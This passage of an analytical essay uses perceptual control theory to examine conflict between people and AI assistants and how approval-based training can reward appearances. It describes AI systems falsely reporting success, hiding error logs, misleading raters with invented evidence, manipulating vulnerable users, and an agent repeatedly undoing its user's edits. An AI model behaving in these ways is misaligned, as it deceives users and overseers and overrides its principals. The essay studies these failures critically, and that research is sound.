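Powers thought conflict was the most serious malfunction of the brain short of physical damage. In a passage from his 1973 book, quoted in *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013), he writes that conflict removes parts of the brain's organisation from action as effectively as a knife would. He was writing mainly about conflict within one person, but his definition also covers conflict between people. His example is two people arriving at opposite sides of a swinging door. Each may push harder when the door moves the wrong way, whereas two rocks rolling into it would stop.

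He adds that better control systems have more violent conflicts. In the table, raising both gains from 10 to 100 hardly changes the compromise, but each side has to push about ten times as hard to maintain it. Higher gain also makes controllers push hard over small disagreements. If the references are 0 and 1 instead of 0 and 10, two controllers with gains of 100 push with about −50 and +50, roughly as hard as two controllers with gains of 10 push over a disagreement ten times as large. Powers and colleagues similarly say that more skilful partners in cooperation come into conflict over smaller differences between their goals or perceptions.

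This helps to explain how conflict disables both sides. Each uses much of its capacity to cancel the other's effort, and each still has an error that its own effort can't remove. Any higher goal that depends on the variable also becomes harder to reach. If the woman wanted a chatty newsletter so that more of her colleagues would read it, she now has a half-formal newsletter and less time to try anything else.

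Agreeing on a word doesn't prevent conflict. In the *Closed Loop* discussion, Powers points out that people who all favour "helping the poor" may disagree about what counts as help and how much of it they want. A user and an assistant's developer could likewise both want "thorough" answers but disagree widely about how long an answer should be. Conventions can remove a conflict when the choice hardly matters. Marken's example is which side of the road to drive on, where almost any rule works as long as everyone who might collide follows it.

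### When the effort keeps growing

The controllers so far push in proportion to their error. Many real ones keep adding effort for as long as the error lasts, like someone leaning harder and harder on a stuck door. Suppose that in every round of editing, the woman and the assistant each add a tenth of their current error to their push. Starting from 0, the formality rises to 4.9 after 20 rounds and then stays very close to 5. The newsletter looks settled, but the effort behind it is still growing. After 100 rounds the two sides are pushing with −47.5 and +52.5, and after 1,000 rounds with −497.5 and +502.5. (If either side reacts late, the formality can also swing back and forth.)

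Nobody can push without limit. If the woman has time for a push of only −20, she reaches her limit after 45 rounds, when the assistant is pushing with +25. After that, only the assistant can push harder. The formality climbs to 9.8 within another 30 rounds and ends at 10. By then the assistant has a push of +30 and no error, while the woman is still pushing as hard as she can and her error is the largest it has been. A small change in what she wants would now make no difference to the newsletter, so her share of control has fallen from one half to zero.

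The side with more room to push generally wins, even if the other has the higher gain. While the formality holds steady, the two pushes must be growing by equal amounts, because any difference would move it. The side with less room therefore generally reaches its limit first. Suppose the assistant adds its whole error to its push every round, ten times the woman's rate, but can never push harder than +15. While both sides can still respond, their gains determine the compromise, and the formality goes to about 9.1, close to the level set by the assistant's instructions. Then the assistant reaches its limit, the woman keeps adding effort, and the formality falls to 0, with her push at −15.

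Giving up suddenly can do more harm than losing slowly. If the woman withdrew all her edits after 45 rounds, the assistant's push of +25 would briefly be unopposed, and the newsletter would shoot far past 10 before the assistant could correct it. Similarly, a drawn bow, which Taylor uses as an example of a structure held steady by opposing tensions, shoots its arrow because one of those tensions disappears.

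Two ordinary control loops that both resist error can produce this kind of escalation without hostility or any special mechanism. *Cycles of Conflict* (McClelland, 2014) offers a computational alternative to the sociologist Randall Collins's theory of how violent conflict escalates. McClelland objects that Collins relies heavily on positive feedback, in which a change feeds its own growth, without specifying it mathematically. In the newsletter model, each loop has negative feedback, and effort grows only because the loops are connected.

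### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. For much of the flight, the pilots and an automatic system were moving the same part of the aircraft in opposite directions. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives the sequence almost second by second.

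The part was the horizontal stabiliser, a small movable wing at the tail whose angle tends to raise or lower the nose. Pilots read its position on a scale where lower numbers mean more nose-down. It stood at 6.6 units before take-off. Boeing had added a system called MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when its wings met the oncoming air at a steep angle. If a sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser to bring the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, and it relied on one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time.

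A faulty sensor can cause a conflict even between controllers that have the same goal. If a controller's perception is too high by b, its output is G(r − q − b), the same as that of a controller with a correct sensor and a reference of r − b. On this flight, the pilots and MCAS both had the goal of keeping the wings from a dangerous angle. But the left sensor read 21 degrees too high, so MCAS behaved like a system with an accurate sensor and a limit 21 degrees lower.

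MCAS first acted when the crew retracted the flaps, and in 10 seconds it moved the stabiliser from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again, which disabled MCAS, although he had no way of knowing that. About three minutes later the crew retracted the flaps again, and MCAS and the captain began trimming against each other. In one typical exchange, MCAS ran for 6 seconds and moved the stabiliser to 4.67. The captain held the trim switch on his control wheel for 7 seconds, then for another second, which brought the stabiliser back to 6.27. Five seconds later MCAS started again.

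The captain kept this up for more than five minutes. Meanwhile the first officer searched for the unreliable airspeed checklist, read it aloud and answered air traffic controllers, who gave the flight eight heading changes after the crew reported a flight control problem. The captain then asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning how much he had been trimming. MCAS ran for 8 seconds and moved the stabiliser from 5.4 to 3.4. The first officer pressed his switch for one second, which brought it back only to 3.5. He kept pulling on the control column with up to 103 pounds of force, but his presses on the switch were too short to undo MCAS's changes. Less than a minute after the handover, the stabiliser was near 0 and the aircraft was diving. KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs by the pilots between the last flap retraction and the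 end of the recording.

The accident fits the model. According to KNKT, the crew were responding to the growing force on the column rather than to MCAS itself, so they were controlling what they could feel. While the captain kept trimming, the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet, a compromise that required constant action from both him and MCAS. It ended when the crew no longer trimmed enough to counter MCAS, which had no other function and could not tire.

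The comparison is less exact in other respects. MCAS acted in bursts rather than pushing harder as its error lasted, and each press of a pilot's trim switch reset it so that it could act again five seconds later. The pilots hadn't reached a physical limit either, because their switches could override the automatic trim at any time. Instead, there was no longer a pilot at the controls who understood the need to keep using the switches and did so.

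An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019 after MCAS mistakenly activated four times. This case is closer to the model's hard limit. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes how the pilots found it harder, and eventually impossible, to oppose the system with either the column or the electric trim.

The evening before, another crew had flown the same Lion Air aircraft to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor and kept control of it. They recognised the problem after 3 minutes and 40 seconds, then used two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. When they restored the power, the automatic movements returned, so they cut it again and trimmed by hand until they landed. In terms of the model, they reduced MCAS's range of action to zero instead of trying to overpower it.

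Before the MAX entered service, Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated unwanted activations of MCAS and judged them no worse than a single one. They assumed that pilots would fully undo each activation and so never fall behind. On other 737s, pilots can stop the stabiliser from moving nose-down by pulling the column back. Boeing blocked this function while MCAS was active, because MCAS could not otherwise work.

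According to a company statement in Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*, Boeing's redesigned MCAS would compare both sensors and act only if they agreed. It would activate only once in response to a false reading, and pilots would always be able to overcome it with the column. Comparing the sensors makes MCAS less likely to oppose the pilots by mistake, and the other changes are meant to ensure that the pilots can still overcome it if it does.

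### Where assistants oppose people openly

Most conversations with an assistant don't look like this. A user who asks for a shorter answer usually gets one, so she has a large share of the control over length. Training on human approval probably encourages this compliance, since people tend to give lower ratings to answers that don't give them what they want.

The equations also assume that both parties can act on the variable directly. In an ordinary chat, the user can change the answer only through the assistant, so the assistant is more like the user's tool than a second controller. The model fits better when both can edit the same thing, such as a document, a calendar or a folder of code.

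An agent, meaning an assistant that carries out tasks with software tools, can end up controlling the same variable as its user. Suppose a programmer deletes a slow test from a project, but her coding agent has been instructed to keep every test. The next time the agent runs, it restores the test. She deletes it again, and the agent restores it again. Because the agent reverses each deletion, the test for the controlled variable shows that it is controlling whether the slow test stays in the project.

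Her gain is unlikely to decide whether the test stays. However often she deletes it, the agent can restore it with little effort, while she has other work to do. It would be better to change the instruction, which removes the conflict, or to withdraw the agent's permission to edit the folder, which works like the switches the earlier Lion Air crew used. If she can do neither, the agent will probably keep the test in place, even if its instruction is out of date and nobody wants the test any more.

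Refusals are the other clear case. A user wants an answer to contain something, the assistant keeps it out, and rewording the request may not change the result. The assistant doesn't need to push harder as she insists, because it is only withholding its own words. It controls only what it writes, so she may be able to get the same thing from a book or another assistant. If many users leave or complain, the developer may change what the assistant refuses. This is a form of countercontrol, in which controlled parties steer their controller through something the controller cares about.

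Sometimes two people give the assistant conflicting instructions. *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* describes a game in which a blindfolded player looks for a ball while others call out "warmer" or "colder". If one friend guides him to a red ball and another to a green one, he can still reach either by listening to only one voice. If he can't tell the voices apart, he may reach neither. An assistant that gets one instruction from a company and another from a customer has the same difficulty unless it can tell who gave each instruction and whose takes priority. The customer may think the assistant is being stubborn when she is really in conflict with the company.

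Open conflict at least leaves the person with an error she can perceive. The programmer sees that the test is back, and someone who is refused knows she hasn't got what she asked for. Either can then look for the cause, try another method or give up knowingly. If the error lasts and concerns something vital, it can also set off reorganization.

A person can notice the opposition, however, without understanding it. The Lion Air pilots felt the column grow heavy and received many warnings, but their manuals and training had never mentioned MCAS. They also got no message that the two angle sensors disagreed, because Boeing's software showed it only on planes with an optional display that Lion Air had not bought. The programmer can understand the opposition more easily if her project records every change and who made it, since she can then see that the agent restored the test and look up the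 instruction it was following.

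## Meeting a goal and making it look met

An assistant can fail its user without opposing her, leaving her goal unmet while she perceives almost no error. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to back up ten folders of photographs from her laptop. She wants second copies to exist, but she sees only a message on the screen. The assistant can reduce the error she perceives by copying the folders or by saying that it has. If she rates the answer immediately, either may earn a thumbs-up.

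There is a simple argument that training on approval will sometimes favour the false message:

1. People judge an assistant's work by what they perceive of it.
2. The less error they perceive, the more they approve.
3. Training makes more frequent whatever raises approval at the least cost.
4. For some tasks, changing how the result looks costs less than changing the result.

If all four premises hold for a task, training on that task favours changing how the result looks, even if the assistant has no wish to deceive. But each premise has exceptions, which limit where the conclusion applies.

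### Where the premises can fail

According to PCT, the first premise is true of every judgement, because people have only their perceptions to go on. But perceptions usually depend on the world, and people can get better ones, as the woman could by opening the backup drive and counting the folders. The premise causes trouble only if what she perceives when she gives her rating can differ from what she wants. This is more likely when an assistant works out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, point out that users of ChatGPT rate its answers without seeing the online material it read to write them.

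Approval also depends on things other than perceived error. A tired rater may pick the shorter answer, and a developer may tell raters to prefer an honest report of failure to a false report of success. Random carelessness only makes ratings noisier, but an instruction to reward honesty changes which answers raters favour on average, if they can tell honest reports from false ones. If the assistant copied nothing and the woman believes its message, she will rate a failure as a success however much she values honesty.

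Training strengthens only behaviour that the model produces while it is being trained, although the third premise makes it sound as if training compares all the options. A model that never passes off a failure as a success never gets rewarded for doing so, and training in honest conduct can make such attempts rarer. But a behaviour that appears once in a thousand answers and scores well will tend to appear more often later. There is also some evidence that training makes models more responsive to whatever earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a model's beliefs about what its grader rewarded affected its willingness to break a promise more late in training than early on.

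The fourth premise is false for many requests. The easiest way to write a program that passes a thorough set of tests is usually to write one that works. Real work also gets easier as assistants become more capable. But the same skills can make a false result more convincing, so the outcome depends on whether the particular task is easier to do or to fake.

### Two costs and one rating

A small model shows how these costs affect what the person gets. It is only an illustration and comes from no published source.

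Let E be the gap between what the person wants and what she has, in this case ten folders without a copy. Real work w closes part of the gap, and appearance b makes a further part seem closed. What she still perceives is the felt error, ε = E − w − b. Suppose that training settles on the values of w and b that minimise

(E − w − b)² + αw² + βb²

The first term is her disapproval, which grows with the square of the felt error. The numbers α and β set how heavily work and appearance are penalised. For a trained model, the penalty could represent computing time, or how hard it is to produce the behaviour reliably.

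At the minimum, a tiny change in w makes no difference to the total, so the derivative with respect to w must be zero. That derivative is −2ε + 2αw, which gives w = ε/α. In the same way, b = ε/β. Substituting both into the definition of ε gives

ε = E/(1 + 1/α + 1/β)

The error in the heated room has the same form, with 1/α and 1/β in place of the gain. They add like the gains of two controllers that share a reference.

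| Cost of work (α) | Cost of appearance (β) | Work (w) | Appearance (b) | Felt error (ε) | Real gap (E − w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 8.33 | 0.83 | 9.17 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 8.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 1 | Impossible to fake | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In the first row, the woman feels as if less than one folder still needs copying, but more than nine do. Swapping the two costs leaves her felt error at 0.83 but reduces the real gap to 1.67. She would rate both assistants equally, so a developer with only her ratings couldn't tell which one had saved her photographs.

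In the last row, the assistant can't fake anything. The woman's felt error is six times as large as in the first row, but the real gap is little more than half as large. When faking is easy, the assistant's work falls from 5 to 0.83, because once she perceives little error, more work would bring little more approval. If a developer made results harder to fake, satisfaction might therefore fall even as users became better off.

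The model has some artificial features. Because costs are squared, the first bit of work and the first bit of appearance add almost nothing to the total cost, so the assistant always supplies some of each. If every unit cost the same as the one before, it would supply only the kind with the lower cost. The model also treats work and appearance as separate, although finished work often looks good without extra effort. It ends at the rating, before the woman tries to open her photographs.

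### Raters who see part of the work

Lang and colleagues prove a similar result without using PCT. In their model, a rater compares two attempts at a task but sees only some of what happened in each, such as the entries in a log. She estimates how good each attempt was from what she believes probably happened, and tends to prefer the one with the higher estimate. If the developer trains the assistant as though she had seen everything, training maximises how good the attempts look to her.

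In their main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use graphics chips. Installing the driver alone is worth 1 point, and installing both is worth 11. If CUDA fails and the log shows the error, the total is −4. The assistant can also add a command that hides error messages, which makes a failure r points worse for the user. If r is 5, a hidden failure is worth −9.

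When the log mentions only the driver, the rater can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, she values the log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1, which is better than the −4 she gives to a visible failure. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. An assistant that shows its errors then averages 3.5 points, both in the rater's estimate and in fact. Training instead selects an assistant that hides its errors, because the rater estimates its average at 5 points when it is really 1.

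In general, hiding errors is advantageous if the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), a threshold of 50% in this case. When Lang and colleagues trained a program on the choices of a simulated rater, the switch from hiding errors to showing them came where the formula predicted.

A rater can also be too suspicious. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only one time in five, so the assistant should stop after installing the driver. A rater who thinks a hidden failure is 80% likely values a log that shows only the driver installation at −7. Trying to install CUDA with the errors visible averages −1 and shows the rater that the assistant is hiding nothing, so training favours the attempt even though it will probably fail.

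The same difficulty with trust arises in a second example, where an assistant installs the programming language Python and should then install NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves no trace. The assistant can produce a longer log that confirms success, but the user dislikes reading it. If NumPy installs successfully 80% of the time and the long log takes one point off the score, a rater who is more than 60% confident that a log without errors means success rewards the assistant for skipping NumPy, while a less confident rater rewards the long log. No level of trust makes training select the best behaviour, which is to install NumPy and keep the default log.

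Lang and colleagues call the two kinds of failure deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the assistant's work looks better than the best assistant's would, and the rater overestimates it by more, on average, than she would the best assistant's. In overjustification, she underestimates the work by less than she would the best assistant's, but the work is worse. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends his whole weekly meeting proving how much he did last week, which leaves no time to plan the next week.

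They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training prefers an assistant that isn't the best, provided that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. How good an assistant's work looks equals how good it is, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. So if one assistant's work looks better than another's but is worse, the rater must be overestimating it by more or underestimating it by less.

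The theorem doesn't establish how often training will select the wrong assistant. The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the assistant behaves in every situation and reasoned perfectly about it, since she could work out its average performance without looking at the log. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. They also admit that people don't calculate expected values or form beliefs about every step of a complex task, though they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad as those in the model. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the result to agents, because evaluators may not have time to read everything an agent did.

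### Withholding evidence for the user's benefit

An assistant that limits what its user sees may still be serving her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that have exactly the same goal as the user, although they may have to learn the goal's details. In the paper, an assistant interferes with the user's observations if it could have given her more information without changing anything else.

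An assistant that shares a person's goal will often reveal bad news. In one example, the assistant installs CUDA on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 point if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she can't tell whether the installation worked, so running the experiment would average −0.5 points and her best choice is not to run it. If the assistant turns logging on, she can run the experiment only when the installation has succeeded, and she averages 0.5 points. The assistant has a reason to expose its own failures because it shares her goal. Training on a rater's approval can instead give it a reason to hide them.

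In another example, the person asks which versions of CUDA she can install. The assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software but can't tell her. It can only remove versions from the list, and its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. If two of the six available versions are compatible, choosing at random gives her a working version a third of the time from the full list and every time from the shortened one.

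The shortened list can mislead her if she doesn't know the assistant's policy, because she may wrongly conclude that the other versions are unavailable. If she does know it, the list tells her which versions are compatible, which the full list would not. Emmons and colleagues prove that someone who knows the assistant's policy can keep her beliefs calibrated, meaning that things she considers 70% likely turn out to be true about 70% of the time. They therefore call the practice interference rather than deception. They also prove that the assistant never needs to remove anything if it can tell her everything it knows. In practice, they expect that it sometimes still will, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

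Less information can also help someone who makes mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command, one worthless and the other worth either 1 or 7 points with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose more accurately when more is at stake. With one version of their formula, the person averages 3.93 points after reading the summary and 3.86 after reading the manual. The person does worse with the manual because they pick the wrong setting 27% of the time when it shows that only 1 point is at stake. The advantage of the summary is small and depends on this assumption about human error. The formula also leaves out the effort of reading a long manual, which is a more obvious reason to prefer the summary.

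In one simulation, a person chooses among five products, each with one feature that she can see and another that only the assistant may know about. If the assistant doesn't know the second feature, hiding products only makes her choice worse. The more it knows about that feature, the more hiding some products helps. But if she chooses almost at random, the assistant does best by hiding all but one, which amounts to choosing for her.

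One of the examples is harder to accept as service. An assistant tries to learn whether someone prefers computers built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, so that it can choose for her later. Only two ordinary computers are available, so it makes one look like a graphics machine and watches which she picks. This helps it serve her, but she chooses based on false information. The trick would be unnecessary if she and the assistant could communicate freely. If she minds being tricked, the model also leaves out one of her goals.

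The hidden CUDA error and the shortened list both leave a person with less evidence, so an observer can't judge an assistant only by how much it shows. The test for the controlled variable is a better guide. If an update made one of the removed versions compatible, an assistant that was serving her would put it back on the list, while one that controlled only how its work looked would have no reason to respond to a change she couldn't notice.

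### If people control only perceptions

If people act only to control their perceptions, as PCT holds, an assistant that supplies the right perception seems to have given them what they were acting to get. It is then unclear why a false message about a backup would serve them worse than a real backup.

PCT describes how behaviour works, which doesn't settle what is good for anyone. Powers also didn't think perceptions are all there is. In *Experience, Reality, and HPCT* (1994), he argues that theories need to propose hidden causes because "there is more to reality than we can experience". In a 1992 discussion in *Closed Loop*, he compares the world to a sealed box covered with buttons and lights. People can learn which buttons keep the important lights on, but they can only guess what is inside. Unseen causes disturb what people control, and he took this as evidence that a world exists beyond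 their perceptions.

In PCT's imagination mode, a control system receives its own reference as its perception, "as though it had controlled perfectly", as Taylor puts it. The error disappears without the muscles doing anything to change the world. But Taylor notes that when he imagines walking upstairs, he still perceives that he is sitting in a chair. Someone who believes a false report has no such second perception to show her that it is false.

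Philosophers have discussed a more extreme case since 1974, when Robert Nozick described the experience machine. In his 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, the machine can give people any experience they want, such as writing a great poem or being loved, for the rest of their lives. Once inside, they don't remember entering. Everyone else can use a machine too, so nobody has to stay outside to help others.

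Most people say they would refuse to plug into the experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014), 84% refused the 1974 version, and in *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018), 71% refused a shorter one. Many philosophers concluded that contact with reality is good for people in itself, and not only because of how it feels. They argue that this best explains why so many people refuse. The refusals don't prove it, since most people could be wrong about what is good for them.

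In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), de Brigard offers a different explanation. He reversed the story by asking students to suppose that their present lives were simulated and that they could unplug. He told some they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, told others they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and did not describe the reality to the rest. He concluded that people tend to prefer the life they already have. If this status quo bias also explains why people refuse Nozick's machine, their refusal is not evidence that they value reality. He makes the same case in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025).

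Weijers thinks both stories produce biased answers. When he asked people to choose for a stranger and removed the advantage of the existing life, the share who preferred reality was about 40 percentage points lower than with Nozick's story, leaving opinion fairly evenly divided. But preferring one's existing life isn't always a bias. *Experience machine experiments* discusses Basil Smith's suggestion that people reasonably want to keep their existing relationships.

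These surveys don't settle whether reality matters in itself. We also can't learn much about assistants from them, because Nozick removed the practical problems from his story. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study had rejected some part of the story, which can include worrying that the machine would break down. That worry is a mistake about the thought experiment but a sensible one to have about an assistant. Nozick's customers also choose the illusion knowingly and never have to act outside it, and neither was true of the woman with the laptop. Someone who would happily enter the machine could still object to losing her photographs.

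### What a false picture leaves uncontrolled

Some requests are only for a perception. If someone asks for a joke and laughs at it, the assistant has met her goal. In most other cases, PCT gives several reasons why supplying the perception isn't enough.

One of them comes from the hierarchy. The woman may have references for perceptions such as "I have checked this" or "this is true", as well as for "my photographs are safe". A bare message would then leave some error, and she would open the drive to correct it. These higher goals make deception harder, or more costly in the cost model, because the assistant has to satisfy more than one reference. But the assistant can fake these perceptions too, with a false list of copied files or a claim that it has verified every one. Higher goals also don't protect someone who doesn't think of checking.

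Another reason is that some variables don't respond to descriptions. An account of a meal can't raise anyone's blood sugar. *On the Regulation of Perception* points out that some substances change how hungry people feel without feeding them. Someone who took one might feel satisfied while her body went short of food, but the lasting error would still drive reorganization.

This limits deception only if the deception affects a vital variable, and a false message about a backup may never do so. Bad business advice might, if the business fails and its owner can't afford food or heating, but that could take years. Reorganization is also random, so it wouldn't show her which piece of advice was wrong. She might give up the business, or stop trusting a friend who had warned her, and keep using the assistant.

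The most general reason is that people need accurate perceptions to deal with whatever happens next. Taylor's example is an illusory chair, which seems real until someone tries to sit on it and falls. The harm a false perception does depends on whether it still changes when the world does, as the heated room shows.

In the earlier example, a dial at 20 kept the room at about 19.4 degrees on a freezing night. If the sensor read 5 degrees too high, the room would settle at about 14.5. That is uncomfortable, but the heating would still cancel nearly all of any change in the weather. If the sensor were instead stuck at 20, the system would detect no error, so the radiator would stay off. The room would fall to −10, the temperature it would have without heating, and from then on its temperature would follow the weather.

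An assistant that praises every draft a little too much is like the sensor that reads too high. The user thinks her writing is better than it is, but she can still tell which drafts are improvements. An assistant that reports a successful backup every evening, whatever happened, is like the stuck sensor. If the backup drive fills up or someone unplugs it, her perception stays the same and she does nothing. She no longer controls whether the copies exist, although she would say everything is fine.

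A perfect experience machine would avoid this problem by controlling everything she perceived afterwards. An assistant usually can't, because she also learns about the world from other people and from trying to use what it gave her. It would have to keep supplying false evidence to maintain the illusion, with growing effort. In the first row of the cost table, she feels an error of 0.83 for as long as the illusion lasts. If her laptop breaks and she opens the backup drive, she discovers the whole gap of 9.17, and by then she can no longer make the copies.

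Her rating won't reflect this discovery unless the developer asks her again. She gave the thumbs-up on the evening she read the message, and it may have gone into the training data long before the laptop broke.

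## What assistants trained on approval turn out to control

The woman who believed her backup had worked pressed thumbs-up before she found out that it hadn't. Researchers can recreate that situation by picking a task whose result they can check, rewarding a model for the approval of judges who can't check it fully, and measuring approval and the result separately. This applies the test for the controlled variable to two candidates, approval and the person's real goal.

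In most of these experiments, approval rose while the outcome people wanted stayed the same or got worse. This is good evidence about what a training run controls, but weaker evidence about what the finished assistant controls, because training changed the assistant between the two measurements.

### Fixed weights and habits

One could fairly object that an assistant controls nothing, because during a conversation its weights usually stay fixed and it receives no score. Peppered moths match the bark they rest on because birds ate the ones that didn't, but a moth placed on a white wall doesn't change colour to match it. On this view, training selected the assistant's habits as birds selected the moths' colour, and a flattering assistant only repeats habits that once earned approval.

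An assistant with fixed weights could still control a variable. A cuttlefish changes its skin when it settles on a different background without changing its genes, and the thermostat in the heated room works without rewiring itself. The assistant controls a variable if its behaviour varies in whatever way keeps that variable near its reference, as Romeo's did when he met a wall.

Suppose the backup assistant has learned to report success whether or not it copied anything. The table, which is only an illustration, shows what to expect from three possible assistants if somebody changes the situation without retraining them.

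| Change | Assistant with a habit | Assistant that controls approval | Assistant that controls the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software deletes every false claim of success | Keeps making the claim | Tries something else, such as a vague report or a forged list of files | Tries again to copy the folders, or asks for help |
| The user says she will be just as pleased with an honest report of failure | Keeps claiming success | Reports the failure | Reports the failure and suggests a fix |
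| The copies disappear after she has given her final rating | Does nothing | Does nothing | Makes new copies |

Real assistants may combine all three. A large enough set of habits, each with its own trigger, would look exactly like control in every situation that training covered. Only unfamiliar situations can distinguish habits from control, and the new behaviour has to appear without further training. If a developer blocks one trick, retrains the model and then sees a different trick, that doesn't count as evidence of control, because the training run found the new trick.

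### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reading comprehension and programming. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on approval. The researchers, who already knew which answers were correct, gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was right. They compared answers from before and after training.

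Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs. If half of a model's answers to the reading questions are wrong, people would accept about 12 more errors in every 100 answers. The trained models backed up wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the simple tests people ran.

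The time limit matters, since people with an hour would probably have caught more of the errors. The models were small by present standards and trained on automatic stand-ins for human judgement, so the people in the study never rewarded them directly. As a test of the finished models, the experiment can't distinguish habit from control, because nobody reacted to an answer while the model was writing it or blocked its usual way of persuading. A general habit of arguing well for whatever it had written would explain the results.

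### Picking out susceptible users

A model's behaviour is harder to explain as one simple habit when it treats people differently according to what will please them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users, played by another language model. A travel-booking assistant learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the system had returned an error, which is almost exactly the backup example. An assistant that gave emotional support learned to encourage harmful behaviour, including drug use, in users who rated it well for doing so.

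The researchers then made only 2% of the users vulnerable to this treatment. The model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and behaved properly with everyone else. This makes the problem hard to find by sampling. An auditor who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

The model's behaviour depended on what would earn the user's approval. But two learned habits and a switch between them could produce the same behaviour, since the model had practised on both groups during training. A better test would have a user who seems gullible turn sceptical halfway through the conversation. An assistant that controls approval should then change its approach, while one that had picked a habit from the user's first message should continue as before.

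The simulation also limits what we can conclude about real people. The researchers chose how many users were vulnerable and wrote the traits that made them vulnerable, so the 2% is not an estimate of how common such users are in reality. Ratings from real users can have a similar effect, as OpenAI found when it released an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, but that version didn't single out a small group.

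### Winning over an audience

Many businesses care more about how many people they win over than about one user's rating. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The audience was GPT-4o-mini playing 20 characters. Each character read two messages, explained what it thought of each and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the messages that the majority preferred. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

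The audience saw the messages but not the product descriptions, biographies and news articles they were based on, so the researchers could measure success with the audience separately from faithfulness to the facts. They used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. The table gives results for the version with comments. A gain of 5 points means that the trained model won 55% of its contests against the untrained one.

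| Model and task | Gain with the audience | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 points | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |

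When populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour are also counted, the problem behaviour increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Both exceptions were in Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate while winning more of the audience.

El and Zou present this as a trade of honesty for success, but their figures support a weaker claim. Llama's gain in sales was more than ten times Qwen's, yet false content rose by about a third of a percentage point in both. Even if every additional false pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, that would account for only about 0.3 of Llama's 5.9 points. Most of Llama's gain must have come from something else, such as better writing or exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag. The falsehoods look more like a side effect of learning to sell than the means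 of doing it. The strongest evidence for such a trade comes from Qwen's social media posts, where false content nearly tripled and the gain was the largest.

The headline numbers are also easy to misread. The 4.9% gain in votes and the 22.3% rise in disinformation appear together in the abstract but come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively. Relative changes also make small numbers look large. A 57% rise in misrepresentation, the largest in the sales task, was an increase from roughly 9 of Qwen's 1,024 pitches to roughly 15.

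The simulated audience predicted real people well in the one case the researchers checked. When they showed people pairs of sales pitches, the trained Llama's pitch won 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, against 55.9% with the simulated audience. This confirms only that people liked the pitches, because the experiment didn't measure whether buyers were worse off. It also gave the trained models no reason to change tactics, so it doesn't show whether those tactics are a habit.

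### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct test keeps the task the same and changes the model's beliefs about what will earn approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by researchers at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, applies this test to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of one training run. The run trained the model only for capability, not safety, so these were not the versions the public used.

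The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores answers. To change that belief, they had language models write thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and meeting transcripts, that treat an invented fact as true. They then trained the model to continue these documents, much as it had learned from ordinary text. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, while another learned the reverse.

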